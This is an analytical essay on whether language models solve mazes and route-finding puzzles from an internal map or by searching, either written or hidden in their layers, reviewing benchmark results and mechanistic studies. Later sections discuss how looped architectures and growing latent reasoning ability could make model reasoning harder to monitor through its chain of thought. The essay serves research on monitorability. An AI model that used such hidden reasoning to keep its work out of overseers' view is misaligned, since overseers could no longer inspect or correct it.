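layers. A route between opposite corners of a 5×5 maze visits at least nine squares. If the model writes each square as a pair of coordinates and each pair takes five tokens, the answer is at least 45 tokens long, and the last token can depend on 45 times as many layers as the first.

The moves already written also make the rest of the problem smaller. After A-C-E, the model only has to get from E to H.

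To produce a correct route, the model must choose the right first move before writing any others, but that move is often easy. A corner square has at most two exits, and if only one is open, the move is forced. The model can start with a forced or lucky move and leave the difficult junctions until it is closer to the goal and has had more forward passes.

Asking only for the first move fixes this problem if the right choice depends on distant roads. It does at A in the eight-place town, where the model must compare both sides of the ring to choose between B and C, though a guess is still right half the time. The number of roads from A to H is harder to guess and also fits in one token, but a model could answer 4 without knowing which way round to go, so it is better to ask for both the first move and the number. A bare road list is again better than a grid, because on a grid the model can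 get the right number by adding the horizontal and vertical distances whenever the walls don't force a detour.

Extra tokens can help even without content. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports tests of frontier models on arithmetic, with and without a count from 1 to 100 as filler. Many models did better with the filler, and the gains were largest for Gemini 3 Flash and the Claude Opus models. GPT-5.5 went from 98.5% to 100% on four-digit multiplication, while GLM-5 showed no significant improvement. The filler gives the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, but it doesn't allow a longer sequence of steps, because the numbers are the same whatever the model has worked out. Written moves provide the extra positions and also allow a longer sequence of steps.

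A single pass may not be enough to join even two facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) includes a test in which the model must give a person's birth year by using a statement that the person was born in the same year as someone else, then retrieving that other person's birth year. This resembles joining two roads. Most of the models, which had up to 8 billion parameters, scored close to chance. Only those from the largest training runs, on a trillion tokens, began to do better, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Frontier models are much larger and can probably join more steps, but when one gives a wrong direct answer, it may still have the facts and have failed to join them.

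The leak's practical importance is less clear. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) compares whole-route answers on grid puzzles with answers given one move at a time. Moving step by step improved the scores of weaker models by up to 5.4%, because they made fewer formatting errors, and lowered those of stronger models by up to 5.6%. In the step-by-step format, models were still three to five times as accurate with an extended chain of thought as with standard inference, so the extra passes that came with each move did not replace written reasoning on these puzzles.

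### Four models and three prompts

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Claude-Haiku-4.5, DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-5-mini on 50 mazes of each size from 5×5 to 9×9. The start and goal were in opposite corners, and each model had to write the shortest route as a sequence of coordinates.

The mazes came in two text formats. The road list format listed each pair of connected squares, for example "(0,0) <--> (0,1)", and then the start and the end. The character grid showed the maze row by row, with "#" for a wall, a dot for an open square, "S" for the start and "E" for the end.

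Li and colleagues used three prompts with each format. The basic prompt asked for the route alone. The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to analyse the maze, consider different routes, choose the shortest and check it for walls before answering. The third asked for the route first and then for an explanation of how the model had found it. These are the results for 5×5 mazes, without worked examples:

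| Model | Road list: route only | Road list: chain of thought | Road list: route, then reasons | Grid: route only | Grid: chain of thought | Grid: route, then reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8% | 86% | 78% | 34% | 34% | 30% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0% | 78% | 74% | 0% | 26% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14% | 74% | 80% | 16% | 30% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32% | 30% | 16% | 32% | 32% | 38% |

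On road lists, a chain of thought raised the scores of three models by 60 to 78 percentage points, far more than chance could produce with 50 mazes. For GPT-5-mini, the difference was one maze. Larger mazes were harder with every prompt. At 9×9, the chain-of-thought scores on road lists were 42% for Gemini, 24% for Claude and DeepSeek, and 8% for GPT-5-mini.

The character grids sharply lowered the same three models' chain-of-thought scores. Gemini fell from 86% to 34% at 5×5 and from 80% to 16% at 7×7. A chain of thought didn't help Gemini on the grids at either size.

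The first two columns of the table show that three models could find routes when they wrote out the steps but could hardly find any when they didn't. This suggests that they had no finished map from which to read the answer, but the third column is a serious problem for that interpretation.

### Good scores with the route first

Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek still scored between 74% and 80% when they gave the route first. If the gain came from searching in writing before the answer, it should have disappeared in this test.

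The models may have ignored the requested order and reasoned before giving the route, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in MazeBench. With three worked examples, DeepSeek's route-only score rose to 48% and its route-first score fell to 44%, which fits this explanation if the examples taught it to give the route immediately under both prompts. But the examples didn't close the gap for the other two models. Gemini scored 32% route-only and 82% route-first, and Claude scored 0% and 78%.

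The wording of the prompt may also have helped. The models' most common mistake was to head straight for the goal through the walls. The route-first prompt included questions about which obstacles and dead ends the model had avoided and how it had made sure the path didn't cross walls. Reading these questions before answering gave the model a much clearer description of the task. The examples may have clarified it too, since they quadrupled Gemini's route-only score from 8% and more than tripled DeepSeek's from 14% without any request for written steps.

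If the models reasoned first, the route-first prompt was a chain-of-thought prompt, and its high scores aren't evidence of how well the models answer directly. If they wrote the route first, they solved about three-quarters of the smallest mazes without a written search beforehand, and their scores on the route-only prompt were far below what they could do. Li and colleagues don't report the order of the text in the replies, which would show which explanation is right.

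Hidden reasoning could also have affected the scores. Li and colleagues don't say whether they disabled it, and *SpatialBench*, their public evaluation tool, lets users choose among the three prompts but displays no setting for it. The providers' defaults differ:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 does no hidden thinking unless the user turns it on, according to Anthropic's guide.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash decides how much to think unless the user sets its thinking budget to zero, as Google's *Gemini thinking* explains.
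- GPT-5-mini reasons at medium effort by default. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* explains that OpenAI models before GPT-5.1 don't support "none", and OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes the "minimal" setting as using few or no reasoning tokens.

If Li and colleagues kept these defaults, GPT-5-mini was already reasoning with every prompt, which would explain why asking for a chain of thought made no difference. Gemini may have generated more hidden reasoning in response to the longer prompts, in which case part of its gain came from that reasoning. Of the three, only Claude's baseline would certainly be free of hidden reasoning.

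Claude's baseline is also the strangest. With the route-only prompt and road lists, it scored 0% on 5×5 mazes, 28% on 6×6 mazes and 0% on all the larger ones. A method of finding routes is unlikely to fail on all 50 of the smallest mazes but solve 14 of the next size. The same pattern, including the 28%, appears with three and with five worked examples. An error in collecting or scoring the replies seems more likely than a real ability that exists only at 6×6.

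### Routes that the scoring may have rejected

Li and colleagues counted a route as correct only if it exactly matched the answer key. Their generator was designed to produce mazes with loops, where two routes can be equally short. In an open block of four squares, for example, going right and then down is as short as going down and then right. If the key contains only one of these routes, the other is counted as wrong.

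It is unclear how often this happened. The paper's only complete road list, which appears in an example prompt for a different task, has no loops. It also has no route from the start to the goal, so it may be missing a road.

GPT-5-mini's results suggest that something other than a failure to find paths lowered its score. When Li and colleagues tested it on 5×5 mazes, it always correctly identified which of two squares was closer by path, but only about 30% of its routes matched the answer key. Ties between routes may explain some of the mismatches, if GPT-5-mini tended to choose a different route from the one in the key. Matching the key is still possible, since Gemini did so 86% of the time with a road list and a chain of thought. A tight output limit could also have cut off GPT-5-mini's replies while it was still reasoning. Checking each route against the maze would show whether the routes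 were wrong or the scoring rejected correct ones.

### Does failure show that there is no map?

Li and colleagues conclude that language models don't develop robust spatial world models. They cite the effect of the prompts, the difference between formats, and experiments in which they repeated questions about the same maze. They expect a language model with a genuine spatial model to do equally well with equivalent descriptions of a maze.

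That expectation is reasonable if "robust" means that the model can build a map from any clear description, but it is too strong as a test of whether the model has a map at all. A road list names every connection. In a character grid, the model has to find the connections by working out which symbols in one row lie directly below symbols in another, even though it receives the rows as a single line of text. A model could do this badly and still form a good map from the list.

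Later models did much better with character grids. When Rodríguez Salgado supplied mazes as text grids, Claude Opus 4.7 did well, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 80 of 100 at low reasoning effort. The scores aren't directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because the mazes were different, the models were allowed to reason, and the answer key accepted more than one shortest path. But they show that not all language models share this weakness with grids.

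Li and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural and that models may encode spatial structure but fail to use it consistently. This caution makes their conclusion about robustness easier to defend, but the experiment can't support the stronger claim that the models had no internal map.

### Newer models without reasoning

In the more recent MazeBench, Rodríguez Salgado tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on and off. GPT-5.4 solved 12 of 100 mazes without reasoning, 85 at low effort and 91 at medium, and GPT-5.5 improved by a similar amount. Poor image reading doesn't explain GPT-5.4's low score without reasoning, because it still solved all eight of the nearly empty grids. It solved only one of 15 mazes in which a quarter of the squares were walls, and GPT-5.5 without reasoning solved two.

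Before judging the route, Rodríguez Salgado checked the model's yes-or-no answer on whether the goal was reachable. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered correctly for 71% of the mazes and GPT-5.5 for 74%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 72%, because 72 of the 100 mazes had a path. GPT-5.4 claimed that there was a path in 25 of the 28 mazes without one. At medium reasoning effort, it made that mistake only six times.

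The yes-or-no result is better evidence against a finished map than a wrong route would be, because formatting errors and ties between equally short paths are less likely to affect a yes-or-no answer. If these models had already worked out which squares were connected, they should have scored much higher than a model that always answers "yes". The result applies only to maps that the models could form from an image and use immediately. They may still have recorded individual walls and openings correctly without being able to join them.

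A test in the eight-place town could separate these possibilities. The experimenter first asks whether a road joins C to E, then asks for the distance from A to H, requiring a direct answer both times. If the model gets the first question wrong, it may have misread the list or misunderstood the format, and its failure on longer routes is weak evidence about whether it has a map. If it answers questions about single roads correctly but fails on routes of three or four roads, it can use the roads but probably hasn't already worked out the distances. It may still have an internal copy of all eight roads but lack the computation to join them in a single pass.

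Success is harder to interpret because a model can succeed without a map of the maze. On the nearly empty grids, for example, a stored rule such as "keep moving towards the goal" is enough. An experimenter can make stored routes unlikely by generating new towns and including junctions where the obvious direction is wrong.

A correct first move in a town with dead ends could still come from a finished map or a hidden search, neither of which leaves any text to inspect. Adding dead ends should eventually make a hidden search fail, because the network has a limited number of layers in which to explore them. A model with a finished table of distances wouldn't need to explore them when the question arrives. But if the town is new, the model has to build that table while reading the prompt, and more dead ends could make that harder too. A drop in accuracy therefore wouldn't rule out a map, but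 if the model kept giving correct first moves as dead ends were added, that would be hard to explain by hidden search alone.

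## Search inside the network's layers

Each layer of a network can build on the results of the previous one, so a network can search step by step through its layers, much as a model can search by writing successive lines on a scratchpad. Researchers have examined the inner workings of small networks trained to find paths and found that these networks work backward from the goal, join short stretches of route into longer ones, or do both.

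### One link back per layer

Suppose the prompt lists the town's eight roads and then asks for the first move from A to H. The network starts at H. One layer finds the road that ends there and reaches G. The next layer follows the other roads from G to E and F, and the layer after that reaches C and D. C is next to A, so C is the answer. The search would reach B, A's other neighbor, only one layer later, so the order in which it reaches C and B also shows which route is shorter.

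Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found this mechanism in a network with six layers and 1.2 million parameters. They trained it on 150,000 trees of 16 places each. In a tree, only one link leads into each place, so the network has to track just one place at a time as it works backward. The prompt listed the links in shuffled order, then the goal and the root, where the path starts. The network had to write the path without writing any working first. On 15,000 new trees, it got the whole path right 99.7% of the time.

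The network's first layer copies the name of each link's starting place onto the token for the place where the link ends. A probe could then read the complete link almost perfectly from the end place's token, but hardly at all from the starting place's token, because a position can't draw on later text. The second layer finds the link that ends at the goal and copies that link's starting place to the last position in the prompt. Each later layer repeats this step from the place just copied. A network with $L$ layers can therefore step back over at most $L-1$ links, which is five here.

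Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with an intervention. If the attention in layer 4 fetches the place three links above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same place there. They swapped such outputs, and the network kept nearly all of its performance for paths of up to five links. This is much stronger evidence than the probe, because it shows that the network uses the copied places as hypothesized.

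To handle longer paths, the network also steps back from other places in the tree, in parallel, and stores the resulting segments at positions whose own content is irrelevant to the task, such as commas. When the chain from the goal meets one of these segments, the network copies the segment and moves up several links at once. Overwriting the segments had no effect on paths of up to four links, very little effect at five, and a large effect beyond that. The network also has a fallback rule that favors a next place that isn't a dead end.

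One small network reaches correct answers using a search, ready-made segments and a rule of thumb, and we can't tell from its 99.7% accuracy which of them produced a given path. The segments don't fit neatly into either category, search or map. A segment stored at a comma in the list of links was there before the network read the goal, so it can't be specific to the question.

It is unclear how far this carries over to large language models. The experiment gave each place two tokens, one for the start of a link and one for the end, which makes the lookups easier. The detailed analysis is also limited to prompts that list the links from the leaves of the tree up to its root.

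### Doubling the reach

Joining segments can be much faster than stepping back one link at a time. Let $R_r(x)$ be the set of places within $r$ roads of place $x$. If every place already has such a set, a single layer can double the radius by combining the sets of all the places in it:

$$R_{2r}(x) = \bigcup_{y \in R_r(x)} R_r(y).$$

In the eight-place town, two of these merges are enough to cover everything:

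| Radius | Set at A | Set at B | Set at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, B, D | A, C, E |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, F | A, B, C, E, G |
| 4 | All eight | All eight | All eight |

At radius 4, A's set contains H, which establishes that a route from A to H exists. But the sets at B and C also contain H, so they don't show which way to go. To choose between B and C, the network needs sets of radius 3, which it can get by combining sets of radius 1 and 2. At that radius, C's set contains H but B's does not.

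*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) reports this kind of merging in six-layer networks built like GPT-2, an early language model, but far smaller. The networks had to name the next place on the way to a goal, in graphs of up to 41 places with one-way links and no loops. One-way links remove the problem at radius 4, because a wrong branch never leads to the goal, so its set never contains the goal. Any move on a path to the goal counted as correct, so the networks didn't need to identify the shortest path.

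The difficulty of such a problem depends on how far ahead the network must look. If $P$ is the right path and $S_1, S_2, \ldots$ are the wrong branches from the start, Saparov and colleagues define the look-ahead as

$$\min\left(|P|, \max_i |S_i|\right).$$

The wrong branches matter because a network can reject a branch by reaching its end. Ordinary random graphs mostly need a look-ahead of one or two links, and a network trained on 883 million of them already did poorly when the look-ahead was five. Another network, trained on the same number of graphs but with look-aheads spread evenly up to 20, was close to perfect. Six layers that each step back one link can't cover 20 links, so this accuracy alone suggests that the network searches faster than one link per layer.

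Saparov and colleagues altered the attention weights one by one, recorded which ones affected the answer, and used these to reconstruct the computation for 2,000 inputs. Path merging explained almost all of the examples in the trained networks and did not appear in an untrained one. However, the merges often fell short of doubling. A network trained on look-aheads of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing larger, and it would probably have gone further if it had learned to double fully.

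The sets in the table don't depend on the traveller's destination. If a network builds them while it reads the roads, it already has a map-like representation when it reaches the question and only has to look up H. Whether the merging counts as search or as building a map then depends mostly on when it happens. In Saparov and colleagues' main experiments, it could happen at any point, because every position could use information from every other, including later ones.

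### What extra layers can do

Merging lets a fixed number of layers cover longer paths. A path of 32 links takes 33 layers with Brinkmann and colleagues' method of stepping back, but only about five merges if each one doubles the length covered. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites theoretical work suggesting that this is close to the best possible, since the number of layers needed to decide which places are connected grows with the logarithm of the graph's size.

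Exact figures for a combination of hidden and written search come from Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*. They consider a network that writes out a depth-first search and uses its layers to look ahead between written moves. For every $k \geq 3$, they prove that a network with $k$ layers can check whether a neighbouring place lies within

$$2^{k-3}$$

links of the goal. The radius is 1 with three layers, 4 with five and 128 with ten. A computer has checked the proofs. Like the networks of Saparov and colleagues, this construction lets each position draw on later ones, which most text-generating models don't allow.

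A bigger radius doesn't always give a better search. Ma and Sojoudi's rule moves to the first unvisited neighbour, in a fixed order, that passes the check, or to the first unvisited neighbour if none passes. In the eight-place town, suppose that order is alphabetical. With three layers, no neighbour of A, B or D lies within one road of H, so the network falls back on alphabetical order at those places. It goes through B, D, F and G and reaches H after five moves. With five layers, every place in town lies within four roads of H, so the check rules nothing out. The network takes the same route to G, but then visits E before H, continues to C, backtracks and reaches H after nine moves. Ma and Sojoudi note this limitation and describe a stronger rule that picks the neighbour closest to the goal.

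Shallow networks can make up for missing layers by writing out more steps. Ma and Sojoudi prove that two layers are enough for the complete written search, with internal states whose size grows only slightly faster than the number of places $N$. A single layer needs states whose size grows with $N^2$ on graphs with many links. This bound is much weaker for trees, because they have few links. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer networks that find paths in trees by writing out the steps. To get from the root to the goal, such a network first writes the path from the goal back to the root, then reverses it.

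These results mean that a model could still be searching even if it stays accurate as an experimenter adds dead ends to a direct-answer test. Both kinds of hidden search process many branches at once, so extra branches require no extra layers. In the branching maze with a goal four steps away, the wrong branches also run for four steps, and the look-ahead is 4 whether each place leads to two new ones or three. Accuracy may still drop, because the internal states have to hold more places and the model has more roads to misread. Lengthening the route and the wrong branches together is a stronger test of whether the model has enough layers to search.

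### Why networks may fail to learn it

A network with enough layers for a search won't necessarily learn one. In the experiments of Saparov and colleagues, networks with eight layers became less likely to learn the task as the graphs grew, until almost none of the 14 training runs at a given size succeeded. Making the networks larger didn't consistently help on graphs of up to 31 places. Letting the networks write out a depth-first search cut the number of layers they needed to three, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training would not produce transformers that search robustly. Their networks were tiny, however, and they left open the possibility that much larger ones could learn to do so.

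Ma and Sojoudi are more optimistic about learning, but for an easier problem. They fixed the first layer of a two-layer network by hand and trained the second on relabelled copies of one small graph. The trained network chose a valid move in all 64,325 test positions, which came from searches of 300 random 16-place graphs. They have not shown that training can find their deeper look-ahead networks.

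*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a failure that has more to do with the training signal than with the number of layers. Its graphs are stars, in which several chains of places lead out from the start and one ends at the goal. The eight-place town has nearly this shape when the road between E and G closes, with one chain from A through B, D, F and G to H and another from A through C to E.

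Suppose a network trains on the route A-B-D-F-G-H. Language models normally learn by predicting each token with the correct earlier tokens in view, a method called teacher forcing. With A-B in view, the next place must be D, because B has no other new neighbour. The network can predict F, G and H in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Only the first move, from A to B, requires looking ahead. Once the network has learned to predict the other places with the cheat, that single token may carry too little information for it to learn a search.

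The resulting network guesses the first move and then follows the chain without error. With two chains, it finds the goal half the time, and *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports the same 50% for its version of the task. To test their explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct earlier moves in the training text with a meaningless token, so the network had nothing to copy. They found that the cheat had been depriving the network of the training signal it needed to learn the first move. However, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that this remedy did not work consistently.

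The other experiments make it unlikely that the transformer itself is the obstacle. Saparov and colleagues also trained a network on stars, but only to predict the next place, which left no easy moves to learn first. It did reasonably well even on their balanced graphs. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their network on whole paths with ordinary teacher forcing, and it still learned to search. This is probably because a tree keeps branching, so later moves are real choices too, and choices close to the goal are easy versions of the ones further away. A wrong first move on a star may therefore reflect the training examples more than how far the network could look ahead.

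### Running the layers again

A model has a fixed number of layers, but it can get past that limit by running them more than once. It does this when it writes out its steps, but each written token names only one place, so the breadth-first search from A to H took seven expansions. The model in *Reasoning by Superposition* instead feeds back an internal state that can hold several places at once. In the eight-place town, such a state could start with A, then add B and C in the first round, D and E in the second, F and G in the third, and H in the fourth. The number of rounds then depends on the distance to the goal, not on the number of dead ends.

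Looped transformers run some of their layers several times before producing a token. This became a public issue in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor (Hashim, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the longest chain of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

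How reassuring this is depends on the mechanism. Doubling the number of layers from $d$ to $2d$ doubles the reach of a network that steps back one link at a time. For one that merges paths perfectly, the reach goes from about $2^d$ to

$$2^{2d} = (2^d)^2,$$

so a reach of 16 would become 256. No one has shown that a large language model merges paths this efficiently, and the small trained networks didn't.

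Loops also make short chains of thought harder to interpret. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts that loops are the reason Astra writes less, and thinks a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so has less backtracking to write down. If so, a newer model that solves a maze in fewer tokens than an older one may be doing the same kind of written search with fewer mistakes, with no more of the search hidden in its layers and no internal map.

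### The question before or after the roads

Experimenters can detect some hidden searches by changing whether the question comes before or after the road list. When the question comes first, the model can search for the route from A to H across the whole list, but when it comes last, the model has only the few positions after the question for that search. A finished map should help about equally in both cases.

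A small experiment in 2024 applied this idea to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, using a search simpler than route-finding. Each item in a list had a few shuffled digits and an index that picked out one of them. The model had to name the item whose selected digit was largest. Both models did much better when they could explain their working first. When they had to reply with a single letter, GPT-4-turbo had some success if the instructions came before the list, but none if they came after it. GPT-3.5-turbo failed in both cases.

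This result is consistent with a hidden search that must run at the list's own positions. But GPT-4-turbo also had trouble reporting the digit of a single item when the instructions came after it. Much of its failure may therefore have come from looking up digits late, a step that precedes any comparison. The experiment also moved the whole task description, so when the list came first, the models read it without knowing the task.

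A version for routes could avoid that second problem. Both prompts would begin with the task, which is to give the first move on the shortest route between two places. They would differ only in whether the names A and H come before or after the road list, with filler to keep the number of tokens after the last road the same. If the model does better with the names first, some of its work on the roads depends on the destination, as expected from a hidden search but not from a finished map.

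Equal scores would be harder to interpret. The model might have a finished distance table, it might have merged paths while reading, as in the table of sets above, or it might fit its whole search into the few positions after the question. The control can therefore provide evidence of hidden search but can't rule it out, and a more capable model is more likely to fit its search into those positions.

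### Better models, weaker evidence

Models seem to be getting better at reasoning without writing out their steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves as the perplexity of the base model (the model produced by pretraining) falls. Lower perplexity means the model predicts new text better. Some architecture changes also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and this ability.

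This seems to conflict with Saparov and colleagues' finding that larger networks were no better at learning to search, but OpenAI's result covers reasoning in general, not routes through a graph. GPT-5.5's low maze score with reasoning switched off also suggests that hidden search was still weak in 2026, at least on images. But there is no good reason to assume that it will stay that weak.

If a model can search inside its layers, the direct-answer test is less informative about whether it has a map. Suppose a test asks for both the first move and the number of roads. A model with a finished map gets both right 95% of the time, while a model without one can only guess and is right 10% of the time. A correct answer then multiplies the odds in favour of a map by 9.5, and a wrong answer multiplies the odds against one by 18. If the model without a map can instead search in its layers and is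 right 80% of the time, those factors fall to about 1.2 and 4.

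## Transfer across queries about the same place

A map of a town should help a model answer many questions about it, while a search starts again for each question. Researchers can therefore also ask several questions about one place and see what the answers have in common.

### What can link two answers

Unlike a rat's brain, which changes as the rat explores a maze, a language model's weights don't change in ordinary use, so answering one question doesn't alter the network. Three things can still link two answers about the same town. Training may have stored the town in the weights, as it does for some real cities. The network may compute internal states at the road list that are useful for both answers. The earlier answer may also still be in the prompt, where the model can use it.

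Deleting the earlier answer tests whether the model was using that text rather than the other two carriers. Suppose the experimenter asks for the route from A to H and then, in the same conversation, for the route from D to E. A second run asks only for the route from D to E, in a new prompt with the same road list. If the model needs more tokens or makes more mistakes in the second run, it had been using the text of its earlier answer. Using an invented town rules out the weights as a source of anything but general skills, such as knowing how to search.

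| Carrier | Still available after deleting earlier answers | Can hold a newly invented town |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No |
| Internal states at the road list | Yes | Yes |
| Text of earlier answers | No | Yes |

When the weights are fixed and the road list comes first, the model finishes computing its states at the list before it reads the question about A and H. Nothing it did for that question therefore survives the deletion. If the answer about D and E still takes little computation, it would have taken little without the earlier work too. The model can carry work from one question to the next only through text. With a map in the weights or at the road list, every answer would take little computation, including the first.

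Shared states alone don't prove that a model has an internal map. The system in *Decision Model Factory* (2026) reuses states to avoid rereading a description for each question, and it would avoid just as much rereading if those states held only eight separate roads.

The experimenter also has to delete the earlier text and recompute what follows, because software can hide text from the model while keeping the states it computed for everything after it. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) compared hiding outdated records with deleting them and recomputing the rest, in 600 cases that required joining two to four facts. On questions about what had been true under the old records, Qwen3-4B was right 74% of the time with the records hidden and 33.5% of the time with them deleted. Two other models also did much worse after deletion. The later states were computed while the old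 records were visible, so they still contained information from them. A hidden answer about A and H could similarly affect the answer about D and E, so a fresh prompt is safer.

The same information can also be more useful in a model's prompt than in its weights. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that networks mainly store what their training task required. A model trained on "X is Y's son" often fails to conclude that Y is X's parent, but has no trouble when the sentence is in its prompt. They make the same argument about a network that has learned to reach one object in a maze and must now find another. Putting the original experience back into the prompt helped in many of their tests, though their retrieval system was guaranteed to find the right experience. Rats can find a new goal without such help, since rats that ignored the food and water in a maze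 when they were neither hungry nor thirsty ran to the right places when they returned hungry or thirsty.

### Choosing the follow-up question

Repeating the question, the simplest follow-up, reveals little about whether a model has an internal map, because the model could give the same route twice by recalling it from memory, searching again or using a map.

Asking for the reverse route, from H to A, is only a slightly better test if the first answer is still visible, since the model can write that answer backwards. Making E-G one-way, from E to G, would make the reversed answer wrong, because it would use that street in the wrong direction. The correct way back would then be H-G-F-D-B-A. If the first answer isn't in the prompt, the ordinary reverse route is a useful test of the weights, because a model that learned a sequence in one direction may not be able to produce it in the other.

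A question with a new start or goal may not be a real test, because the old answer may already contain the new one. Every stretch of a shortest route is itself a shortest route, so A-C-E-G-H contains shortest routes for ten of the town's 28 pairs of places. The written breadth-first search from A notes where it found each place, and those notes contain shortest routes for 16 pairs. Each of the other 12 pairs has one place among B, D and F and the other among C, E, G and H. For nine of them, joining the notes at A gives a route that is too long. From D to E, for example, the joined route goes through B, A and C and takes four roads, while the route through F and G takes three.

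The last kind of follow-up asks for a distance that the model could work out from earlier ones. Two known distances usually only set limits on a third:

$$|d(x,y)-d(y,z)| \leq d(x,z) \leq d(x,y)+d(y,z).$$

D is two roads from A, and A is two roads from E, so D and E are at most four roads apart, but the shortest route between them is three roads. Adding the two distances gives the exact answer only when the middle place is on a shortest route. This works for A to H through G (three roads plus one) because every route to H passes through G.

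### When a map pays for itself

Suppose a fresh search costs $s$ tokens, building a map costs $M$ and reading an answer from it costs $r$. For $k$ questions, the map is cheaper when

$$M + kr < ks, \quad\text{or}\quad k > \frac{M}{s-r}.$$

With the invented values $s=75$, $r=10$ and $M=200$, the threshold is about 3.1, so the map is cheaper from the fourth question.

| Questions | Tokens with fresh searches | Tokens with a map built once |
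|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 210 |
| 3 | 225 | 230 |
| 4 | 300 | 240 |
| 10 | 750 | 300 |

The number of tokens used for each answer is more informative than the total. A model that searches in writing every time uses about 75 tokens per question. If it writes out a distance table first, it uses 210 tokens on the first question and 10 on each later one. If it copies from old answers, the count falls unevenly, depending on how much each new route overlaps with the old ones. If it builds a map in its internal states at the road list, it writes no tokens for the map, so every answer takes 10. A hidden search also takes 10 tokens per answer, so token counts can't distinguish it from an internal map.

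In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) measured a saving of this kind on mathematical word problems. A model received the background of a problem before the question, wrote down inferences that might be useful, and later answered from its notes. When ten questions shared a background, this preparation cut the average cost per question by a factor of up to 2.5. Because the notes were text in the prompt, the result is not evidence about internal maps.

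The figure also depends on how Lin and colleagues weighted the tokens. They counted each token written after the question as ten written before it, because users pay more for fast replies. With that weighting, the invented map above would have the lower total from the first question, at 300 units against 750. Preparation also helped more when the question was easy to predict from the background. Similarly, a table of distances to H is of little use to someone going to B.

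### One missing road and nine wrong routes

A faulty map should cause the same fault in many answers. Suppose a model's map of the town lacks the road E-G. The shortest route uses that road for nine of the 28 pairs:

- E to D, F, G and H
- C to F, G and H
- A to G and H

On these pairs, the model should go the long way round the ring. For C to G, it should answer C-A-B-D-F-G, which takes five roads instead of two. It should answer the other 19 pairs correctly.

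Its overall accuracy would be 68%, and a model that starts a new search for each pair and makes random mistakes could score the same. But random mistakes would be scattered across the 28 pairs. If every set of nine pairs were equally likely, the chance of getting exactly these nine wrong would be about one in 6.9 million. Each missing road also produces a different pattern of errors. Without A-B, for example, six pairs go wrong, and without D-F, eight do.

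The experimenter doesn't need to know in advance which road is missing. They can use half of the questions to find the road whose absence best explains the errors, then test whether its absence also predicts the errors in the other half. Each question needs its own prompt, because a wrong answer could influence later answers in the same prompt.

A clear pattern would show that the answers draw on one faulty record, so the test is good for ruling out independent slips and separately stored routes. But it can't distinguish a finished layout from a list of seven roads that the model searches again for each question. If the network misreads E-G in the road list, before any question arrives, a fresh search for each pair will miss the same road every time.

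### Asking the same maze question twice

Li and colleagues also tested whether models reuse what they have worked out. They gave the four models from the maze-solving experiment a road list and four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the square (4,3) is closer by path to (0,3) than to (1,3). The fourth question repeated the first. They again used 50 mazes of each size and put all four questions in one prompt, so the models could see the repetition before answering.

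They then measured how closely the explanation for the repeated question resembled the original. One measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. They also had Llama-3.1-8B score, from 0 to 100, how much of the original explanation's information the later one contained. The accuracies below are averages over the five sizes, and the other columns give the range across sizes.

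| Model | First answer correct | Repeated answer correct | ROUGE-L | Llama's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 81% | 89% | 0.57–0.85 | 90–97 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 77% | 0.52–0.89 | 82–93 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 49% | 49% | 0.36–0.40 | 85–88 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 54% | 78% | 0.08–0.27 | 87–88 |

Gemini wrote out its breadth-first search again for the repeated question. GPT-5-mini also repeated its work, giving the shortest paths and comparing their lengths. Claude often referred to its earlier answer with phrases such as "From my previous analysis", and DeepSeek mostly gave only the verdict.

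Overlap is therefore a poor measure of reuse, and ROUGE-L comes close to measuring the opposite. A model that repeats a whole search produces nearly the same words twice, while one that writes "as before, yes" repeats almost none. Llama's scores have the same problem. Gemini, which started again, scored higher at every size than Claude, which cited its earlier work. A third measure, based on similarity of meaning, barely distinguished the models, with values from 0.81 to 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 means no measured similarity.

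Claude scored the same on the repeated question as on the first at every maze size: 50%, 60%, 32%, 52% and 50%. It almost certainly copied its verdicts. But those verdicts were no better than chance, so reusing them gives no evidence of an internal map.

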